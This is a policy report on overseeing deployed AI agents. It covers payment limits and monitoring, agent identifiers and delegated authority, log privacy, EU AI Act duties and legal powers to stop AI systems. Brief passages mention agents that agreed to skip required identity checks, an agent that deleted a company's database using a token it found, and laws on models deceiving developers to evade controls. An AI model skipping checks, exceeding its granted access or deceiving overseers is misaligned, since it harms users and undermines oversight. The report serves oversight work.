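Limits on an agent's actions can reduce the harm from failures that nobody predicted. A €2,000 payment limit restricts the loss from a misread invoice, a forged email or a cause that nobody has thought of. The person who sets it has to predict only that a large payment could be harmful. Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore only partly right when they argue that limits alone assume people can predict failures, while monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. Monitors also depend on some idea of what harm looks like,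 whether from written rules or labelled examples.

Their reply is stronger for harm that stays within the limits. The bookkeeper's agent must be able to pay suppliers, and a €1,250 payment to a fraudster uses the same permission as one to the paper company. Tighter limits would eventually stop the agent from doing its job. Anthropic says that isolating Claude Code from the rest of a computer is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

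The two approaches also make each other more effective. Limits remove some actions entirely, which leaves fewer for the monitor to check. Monitoring shortens the time during which an agent can keep causing losses within its limits:

largest possible loss = daily limit × days until someone notices.

The bookkeeper's agent ran on 22 weekdays between the forged payment and the end of the week before the supplier complained. With a limit of €5,000 a day, a fraudster who controlled several suppliers' bank details could have taken up to €110,000 in that time. A check that detected the first changed account number on the same day would have limited the loss to €5,000, and one that held the payment would have prevented it.

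## Who can see what an agent does, and how is it traced to someone responsible?

Several companies and people can each see part of an agent's work, but usually none can see all of it. After the bookkeeper's wrong payment in May, the deployer had the forged email in its log, the payment provider knew which account had received the money, and only the bank holding that account knew who had opened it. Tracing an agent to someone responsible means connecting records like these. Agent identifiers and proof of delegated authority help with this, but they also make it easier to watch the people who use agents.

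### What each party can observe

The table covers a typical case, in which the user subscribes to an agent that runs on rented machines and uses another company's model. The employer is the organisation the user works for. The computing provider owns the machines and rents them to the deployer.

| Party | What it can usually observe | What it usually cannot observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The text of each request to the model, and the answer or tool call the model writes | Which requests belong to one task; whether an action was real or a test; checks that people make afterwards |
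| Deployer | The instructions, memory, approvals and full trajectory | What tool providers do with the data they receive; effects outside the connected tools |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own service, their credentials and their results | The email or instruction behind a request; calls to other services; sometimes, whether a person or an agent is acting |
| Employer | Company accounts and devices, and any logs the deployer shares | Agents that staff run on private accounts or devices |
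| User | Their own instructions, the agent's answers, approval requests, and changes in their accounts | The system prompt; what a tool's code does; steps the product doesn't display |
| Computing provider | Who rents the machines, and how much computing they use | What the agent is doing and for whom, unless the provider inspects its customers' data |

The deployer generally has the best view of what an agent does because, as Chan and colleagues explain, the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the deployer's systems by default. The deployer may still choose not to collect them, to respect its users' privacy.

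### Why the records are hard to connect

Requests reach a model developer one at a time. If the bookkeeper's agent takes 40 steps in a morning, the developer receives at least 40 requests, mixed with requests from the deployer's other customers. Anthropic has no reliable way to sort such requests into sessions. Each request normally repeats the conversation so far, so a developer could try to match requests that overlap, but this would fail when the scaffold condenses the conversation or starts a sub-agent with a new conversation. The deployer could attach a session number to every request, but this would let the developer track each customer's work through the day.

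A tool provider sees only the requests to its own service, and it may not know that they come from an agent. When the agent logs in to a supplier's website with the bookkeeper's password, the supplier may record the visit as the bookkeeper's.

Contracts can also limit what companies keep. Chan and colleagues describe cloud companies that offered some business customers a model service without logging, while still checking for abuse in real time. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. These examples date from 2023 and 2024, so the terms may have changed. Such terms protect trade secrets, but logs kept for 72 hours would be gone by the time a supplier complained a month later. A deployer that wants a log under these terms has to keep its own.

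### Agents that users run themselves

A user can download an open model and a scaffold and run both on their own computer, with no deployer involved. Nobody else has the agent's trajectory unless the user records and shares it. Chan and colleagues note that these users would have to provide their own identifiers, monitoring and logs. Some wouldn't bother, and those who intend harm would have good reason to avoid it.

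Computing providers could help in some of these cases by looking for customers who use very large amounts of computing, finding out whether they are running agents, and asking for proof of safeguards. That might reveal someone running thousands of agents, but one small firm's agent wouldn't stand out, and if it ran on the bookkeeper's laptop, no computing provider would be involved.

Tool providers could instead refuse agents that don't identify themselves. A bank might require a digital signature from each agent, but an agent can avoid this check by using the bank's website as a person would. The bank could add tests that distinguish people from software, or ask for identity documents before risky actions, but agents may learn to pass the tests and could present forged or stolen documents. Chan and colleagues expect many users to choose the official connection anyway because it is more convenient.

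### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests that indicates that an agent is acting. The identifier's designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can read it and how specific it is.

How an agent's output is marked depends on the type of output. An image can carry a watermark, though a determined user may be able to remove it. A request to a payment service can include a line in its header, the part of a web request that describes the sender. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing. For the bookkeeper, this could mean marking payments and emails to suppliers but not searches of her own files.

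Her bank, the payee, the company that connects the agent to the bank, and other agents might be able to read the identifier. They don't all need the same information. A supplier may only want to know whether software wrote an email, while the bank may want to know which agent requested a payment.

A general identifier shows only that some agent is involved, which is enough to count how often agents make payments. An investigator needs an identifier that points to one agent. That identifier also needs protection against copying, or a fraudster could put the number of the bookkeeper's agent, Assistant 88, on their own requests. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods like those that prove where software came from.

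### The agent card

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent card" for the further information attached to an identifier. The table shows what the card for Assistant 88 might contain.

| Subject | What a card can include | Entry for Assistant 88 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underlying system | Training, components, test results, past incidents | Model 4.2, with its results on prompt-injection tests |
| This particular agent | Tools, scaffold, permissions, goals, who started it | Mail, files, browser, and payments up to €2,000 with approval |
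| People and companies involved | User, deployer, developers, computing provider | The bookkeeper, her firm and the deployer |

If a regulator received complaints about an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

The card is useful only if its contents are true. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, has a simpler document also called an Agent Card. It gives the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. Its publisher can sign it to show that nobody has altered it since. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that no outsider confirms what the card claims, so a dishonest operator can publish false claims.

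A card can also go out of date. If nobody had updated the bookkeeper's card since the winter, it wouldn't list her browser. Otsuka and colleagues describe one proposal that includes a fingerprint of the model and software version in an agent's identity, so any change to the model invalidates that identity. If the fingerprint also covered memory, Assistant 88 would need a new identity after nearly every run, and her bank would have trouble recognising it.

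NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has not settled whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task, and it requests comment on the question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). A reasonable compromise might be a permanent identifier for the agent and a separate version number for its configuration.

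### One payment from user to bank

An identifier doesn't prove that an agent has permission to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to the agent. If the agent borrows the bookkeeper's login, it provides neither, and the payment provider records that she made the payment herself. With proper delegation, the €1,250 payment could go as follows.

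The firm's owner has authorised the bookkeeper to pay suppliers. The bookkeeper authorises Assistant 88 to request payments of up to €2,000 until the end of the year. The payment provider issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the person and the agent in separate fields. Otsuka and colleagues call this "on-behalf-of" delegation. Any service that receives the token can check that Assistant 88 is acting for the bookkeeper.

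At 07:12 on 14 May, the agent asks to pay invoice 4417. The payment provider sends the payee's account number, the amount and the invoice number to her phone. She approves them, and the phone signs the instruction with a secret key. Others can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the account number. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses such signed instructions, called mandates, and returns receipts.

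The approval request can reach her phone even when she isn't using the agent. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could answer such requests as fast as agents can produce them. That objection matters less for a firm that handles 20 invoices a week than for one that handles 20,000.

The payment provider then checks the token, the signature and the limit. It also checks that she hasn't withdrawn the authority and that nobody has already used this instruction. Simultaneous payments need particular care because they can exceed a running limit together. Suppose the firm has a daily limit of €5,000, the agent has spent €4,000, and two payments of €900 arrive at the same moment. Each would fit within the limit, but together they would bring the total to €5,800. The protocol proposed in *Provable Authority* prevents this by reserving part of the limit for a payment before issuing a single-use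 pass.

Finally, the payment provider instructs the bank, attaches the agent's identifier and sends back a receipt. In a dispute, an investigator could trace the payment reference to the signed instruction, then to Assistant 88, the bookkeeper and the owner who authorised her.

All of these checks would have passed on 14 May, because the bookkeeper signed an instruction that contained the fraudster's account number. Proof of authority shows who approved a payment, but someone still has to confirm the payee. Such proof also wouldn't help with a purchase made using the card stored in her browser, unless the shop asked agents to identify themselves. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which identifies agents to merchants, could help if both the shop and the agent used it.

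A newer version of AP2 covers payments with no human present. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale, using instructions its user authorised beforehand. The bookkeeper could similarly authorise an agent to pay all invoices under €200 from ten suppliers. Her signature would then prove that she had allowed payments of that kind, but not that she had seen any particular one.

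### Sub-agents and stored passwords

Delegation becomes harder when an agent passes work to another agent. If Assistant 88 starts a sub-agent to collect invoices, the sub-agent should be able to download files but not make payments. Each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them:

sub-agent's permissions ⊆ agent's permissions ⊆ bookkeeper's permissions.

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that let every service in a longer chain trace the authority back to a person. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. One might use "read invoices" and another "billing access", and software can't tell from the names whether the second is broader. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes research systems whose credentials include explicit limits, but a limit helps only if the next service can interpret it.

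It is also safer if the agent never holds the user's passwords. A "token vault" is a separate program that stores the credentials and either makes the call for the agent or gives it a short-lived pass for that call. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a powerful token in an unrelated file. If the company had kept the token in a vault, it would not have been in that file.

Ordinary software, rather than the model, should also decide whether identity checks are necessary, because models may skip them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents had to verify each other's identity before working together but occasionally agreed to skip the check.

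### Standards and projects in late 2026

Parts of this system already work, but companies have no common standard for all of it. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. It handles a single step of delegation well. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, is mature enough for production use, but it doesn't determine what a program may do. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses both OAuth and SPIFFE in production.

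Agent platforms and security products also increasingly issue their own identifiers. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), each uses a different format. A bank checking agents from ten platforms might have to support ten formats.

Payment companies are trying to agree on common standards. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords, formed a working group on how users delegate to agents and began work on specifications for payments by agents. As starting points, Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what a user has authorised. The announcement gave no date for finished specifications.

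In the United States, NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. On 27 October it published ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should be distinct from the people it works for, traceable to whoever launched it, and unable to alter the record of its actions. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable.

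NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations, then a guide with worked examples. In November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the work as a "potential" project and invited comments.

The available figures suggest that many organisations are far behind these plans. Otsuka and colleagues cite a source in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. They don't give the sample size or method, and practice may have changed since April. If agents share a key, a service provider can tell that one of the organisation's agents acted but not which one.

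### When an agent's log describes a person

If agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents becomes almost the same as information about the person. The log of the bookkeeper's agent could show when she starts work and how long she takes to approve a payment. Because the agent reads her mailbox, the log could also include a message from her doctor or a sick note from a colleague who may not know the agent exists.

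A deployer can reduce the problem by recording less. For some purposes, it is enough to know that an agent used the payments tool, without knowing the payee or the amount. Deployers can also remove users' names, but an invoice number or an unusual supplier might still identify the firm. Or they can store a reference to a document instead of a copy. If the log entry for 11 May contained only the forged email's identifier, the bookkeeper could open the email in her own mailbox, unless someone had deleted it.

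Limits on access can protect details that the deployer has to keep. Someone investigating the wrong payment needs the runs of 11 and 14 May but not the rest of the year. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders should get the least information that serves a legitimate purpose. Outsiders might be allowed only approved searches, or have to give a compelling reason for each record. An independent adjudicator could decide on requests for records that identify a user.

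Limits on retention conflict more directly with the need to investigate. A deployer could delete full text after 90 days and keep tool names, amounts and approvals for several years. The relevant text would still have been available when the paper supplier complained in June, but an investigator looking for bias that emerged over years would have full text for only the last 90 days. Real-time monitoring doesn't require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a message filter that deletes harmful content without keeping the chat. Monitoring without a log suits clear rules such as spending limits, but it leaves no evidence of harm that nobody recognised at the time.

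### What grouped analysis hides

Companies can also use systems such as Anthropic's Clio to study how people use agents without having staff read individual records. In Anthropic's February study of API calls, software averaged a model's risk ratings for each group of similar calls, then removed any group with too few calls or customers.

Each published group of calls must include a minimum number of customers because one firm might make 10,000 similar calls, and publishing a group of only those calls could reveal its business. But with a minimum of 20 customers, an unusual use by three firms would never appear, however many calls they made.

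Averages can also hide rare cases within a large group. If a group has 95 calls with a risk score of 1 and five with a score of 9, its average is only 1.4. Researchers couldn't easily check such a result because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying API data by hand.

Even totals can reveal something about one customer. Suppose a published count of firms in a town that use payroll agents rises from 41 to 42 in the week a new firm subscribes. A reader could guess what the new firm is doing. Differential privacy, which Chan and colleagues suggest for summary statistics, adds random noise to hide such changes. If each firm can change a count by at most one, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of

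√2 / ε,

where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8. This makes it hard to tell 41 from 42 and barely affects a count of 10,000, but it makes a count of three almost meaningless.

A deployer can add a real-time check for dangerous actions, which can flag a single case even if few customers do the same thing. A new use that looks harmless could still escape both.

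### Surveillance and concentrated power

Agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through one company. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use this for excessive surveillance, and that companies could sell the data inappropriately. Asking computing providers to look for agents would add to the danger because a handful of companies dominate that market, and monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

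An employer that pays for an agent may expect access to its logs. The bookkeeper's firm has good reason to check its payments, but it could use the same records to compare her speed with a colleague's or to ask why one approval took 46 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues raised a similar concern about tracking how staff review agents' work. Close surveillance might also encourage people to use private accounts, which would leave the employer knowing less. A firm could reduce these risks by giving managers only payment records and error counts, and opening full trajectories only after an incident.

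Identifiers could also give large deployers more power. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies' agents, even if the companies collected too much data or supported the user's language poorly. Anyone who ran their own agent might lose access to useful services. Chan and colleagues suggest open-source software that lets such users add identifiers, with independent bodies to certify them. They base this idea on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for secure websites. They also suggest starting with voluntary standards, though they recognise that malicious users may ignore them.

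A more general reply is that scrutiny can increase with risk. Services that handle payments or dangerous chemicals could require agent identifiers even if most others do not, and business use could face stricter requirements than personal use. The argument is convincing for payments, because banks already know who their customers are and an agent identifier reveals little more. It is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because a harmless-looking task can turn into a dangerous one, as in the Comet demonstration.

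Thresholds also create a need for information about payments below them. If agents had to identify themselves only for payments of €2,000 or more, a fraudster could avoid identification by sending five payments of €500 through different deployers. An investigator could add them up only if each carried an identifier that led to the same person. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission similarly collects identifying information on large traders so that it can combine data from their accounts at different brokers. Small payments by agents might therefore need identifiers too, but these could be code numbers that only an authorised investigator can match to a name.

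## What do law and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on AI, and its strictest duties depend on a system's intended purpose. This approach works for a product with one use, such as software that analyzes X-rays, but works poorly for a general assistant, because the seller may not specify a purpose and a customer can choose a new one by typing a sentence. Guidance from Singapore and from United States agencies fits configured agents better, but it is voluntary.

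### Duties tied to an intended purpose

Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. The "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses the system for work. So the company that serves a general assistant is normally the provider, and a firm that subscribes to it is the deployer.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products. Others have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

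The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this approach for high-risk systems. But its new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent also covers systems that were not built for this, if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar test for high-risk systems could cover an assistant that customers predictably use for hiring, regardless of its terms of service.

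### A general assistant that screens job applicants

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm is in the EU and is hiring a clerk. The owner connects the firm's assistant to the applications mailbox and writes, "Score each applicant out of ten and send a polite rejection to anyone below six." Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as converting applications to one file format, but not systems that profile people. Scoring applicants would normally count as profiling.

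Article 25 determines who takes on the provider's duties. A deployer becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The answer therefore depends on what the assistant company told its customers:

| What the company offered | Likely provider of the screening system | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
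| An assistant advertised for ranking applicants | The assistant company | Screening is part of the purpose it specified |
| A general assistant whose terms forbid use in hiring | The firm | The firm gave it a new, high-risk purpose |
| An assistant for "any office task", with no mention of hiring | Unclear | "Any office task" may or may not include hiring |

The unclear case has at least two plausible readings. One is that "any office task" includes hiring, so the firm changed nothing and the company was selling a high-risk system all along. Another is that such a general description doesn't specify a high-risk purpose, so the firm created one with its instruction. A third argument is that only a provider can set the intended purpose, so a customer's prompt merely departs from it. That would leave nobody with the provider's duties, which is hard to reconcile with Article 25's mention of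 general-purpose systems.

If the firm is the provider, it must manage risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The July amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, but the firm still can't see the system prompt or how the developer trained the model. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to supply information and technical access. However, it waives the duty to hand over documentation if the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which the assistant company could do with one sentence in its terms. The firm could then lack the documents it needs to carry out its duties.

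Making the assistant company responsible would put the duties on the party better able to test the system. But the company might then have to meet the high-risk requirements for every Annex III use its customers could choose, so it would have a strong incentive to exclude those uses in its terms.

### Logs, oversight and monitoring

Once it is clear who the provider is, the Act divides the remaining duties as follows:

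| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, suspend its use if it may pose a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
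| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

If the firm becomes the provider, it has the duties in all four rows. But the logs may be on the assistant company's servers, and Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under a party's control. The assistant company would no longer be the provider of this system, so the firm would need a contract requiring that company to keep the logs and hand them over. Six months of logs is also too little for investigating hiring bias that emerges over years.

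The firm could meet the oversight duty by having the owner review every rejection before the agent sends it, but that would help only if the owner read the applications.

Article 72 creates a different problem, because a firm with 40 applicants a year will learn little about bias from its own results. The company that provides the assistant could compare results across hundreds of similar firms, but it would have to process the applicants' personal data to do so.

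### Application dates and supervisors

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union moved the date for the high-risk rules, which include Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it also covers only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect on the firm before December 2027. Laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime.

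The amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III begin.

Systems on the market before a cut-off date get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this rule gives no test for agents that users keep reconfiguring. If the owner later connects a tool that looks up applicants on social media, the firm might argue that this doesn't significantly change the design, and a regulator might disagree.

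Two authorities could also supervise the same agent. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise other companies that use those systems. So the AI Office might supervise the assistant while a national authority supervises the firm. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

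### Duties on model providers

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. These duties apply whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring.

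A voluntary Code of Practice gives model providers one way to show that they comply. Signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable. Systemic risks under the code include humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model, but would not normally include one firm's biased hiring agent. The rules for models therefore don't fill the gap that Article 25 may leave for configured agents.

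### Singapore's guidance for agents

According to Perez, Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". The report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May.

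Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles and divides the work according to what each party controls. On logging, for example, the agent's developer should build a system that records inputs, tool calls and results and lets users inspect them. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own use and protect the records from tampering. Cloud platforms should isolate sessions from one another. Whoever controls the environment an agent runs in should be able to stop the agent and reverse its effects.

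This division largely avoids the problem with intended purpose, because the assistant company would build the same logging system whether its customer pays invoices or screens applicants. But the task lists have no separate entry for users, so a firm that connects its own tools and sets its own permissions would have to follow the list for deployers. The companion report also calls its findings exploratory and lists who is responsible when an agent fails as an unresolved question.

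The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends giving each agent only the tools it needs and tracking its identity. It says organisations should require human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. They should also check after release that the agent still works as expected. For the firm, rejecting an applicant would be a high-stakes decision, so a person should approve it. The framework is guidance, although the companion report sometimes writes that it "mandates" such checks.

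Scholars also disagree about whether dividing up the duties is enough. Kolt compares agents with human representatives, who have discretion and often know more than the people they act for. He doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and penalties) will work well for agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Perez objects that research on agency law and human oversight has not settled who may stop an agent, or on what evidence. On this view, a firm could comply with every logging rule and still have nobody with clear authority to act on what the logs show.

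### United States standards and state laws

The United States has no general federal law on monitoring deployed agents. The main instruments have different legal status and cover different things:

| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Reviews of performance and risk, and ways to shut a system down |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary; work in progress | Standards for agents |
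| Executive Order 14,409 (June 2026) | Directs officials to design a voluntary scheme | Government access to advanced models before wider release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls and outside audits |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on developers of frontier models | Reports of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding on such developers from 1 January 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents |
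| Companion-chatbot laws in 12 states | Binding on operators | Disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, and referrals to crisis services |

NIST's report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, identifies gaps but sets no requirements.

The California and New York laws come closest to regulating the behaviour of deployed models. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement would not cover a hiring agent that wrongly rejects older applicants, or the bookkeeper's payment to a fraudster. The duty also falls on the developer, not on the customer who configured the agent. Perez's survey leaves out employment-discrimination law, which could still apply to a biased hiring agent.

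### Legal powers to stop an agent

Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined in 2026, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system or service:

| Law | Who can stop it or order a stop | What stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The organisation using a high-risk system; authorities can order its withdrawal or recall | The system in use, or its availability |
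| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister, after finding a violation of safety duties | The violation, which may mean ending the service |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | The developer or provider after a serious incident; government agencies when necessary | The system, temporarily or through a recall |
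| China's 2023 rules on generative AI and 2026 rules on human-like AI | Regulators, for example if a provider refuses to correct a problem | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed the system, if a customer disables its labelling of AI content; public lawyers can sue | That customer's use |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no authority the power to press it. If a firm's hiring agent started to reject every applicant with a gap in their employment, the firm would have to suspend it. A national authority could order the operator to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules within at most 15 working days. A large recruiter's agent that rejected 200 people a day could reject 3,000 in that time. The Commission can also order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it,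 but withdrawing a model because of one firm's agent would affect all of the model's customers.

Governments can also use powers that were not written for this purpose. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It fully restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order. The episode shows that a government can stop a model quickly, but a broad order can cut off many users who have done nothing wrong. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to suspend a particular pattern of use, which could be more precise. It had not become law as of early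 October.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology for it was missing. Among agentic systems the pattern reversed, with 30 technical gaps and five legal ones. This is only weak evidence that office assistants need better off-switches more than better laws, because 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Ratings of a system's autonomy were also among the less reliable parts of the classification.

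Stopping a software agent can still be difficult if several parties run parts of it. The firm might switch off its assistant while a sub-agent on another company's server kept sending rejections. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and an emergency power to order infrastructure companies to stop it.
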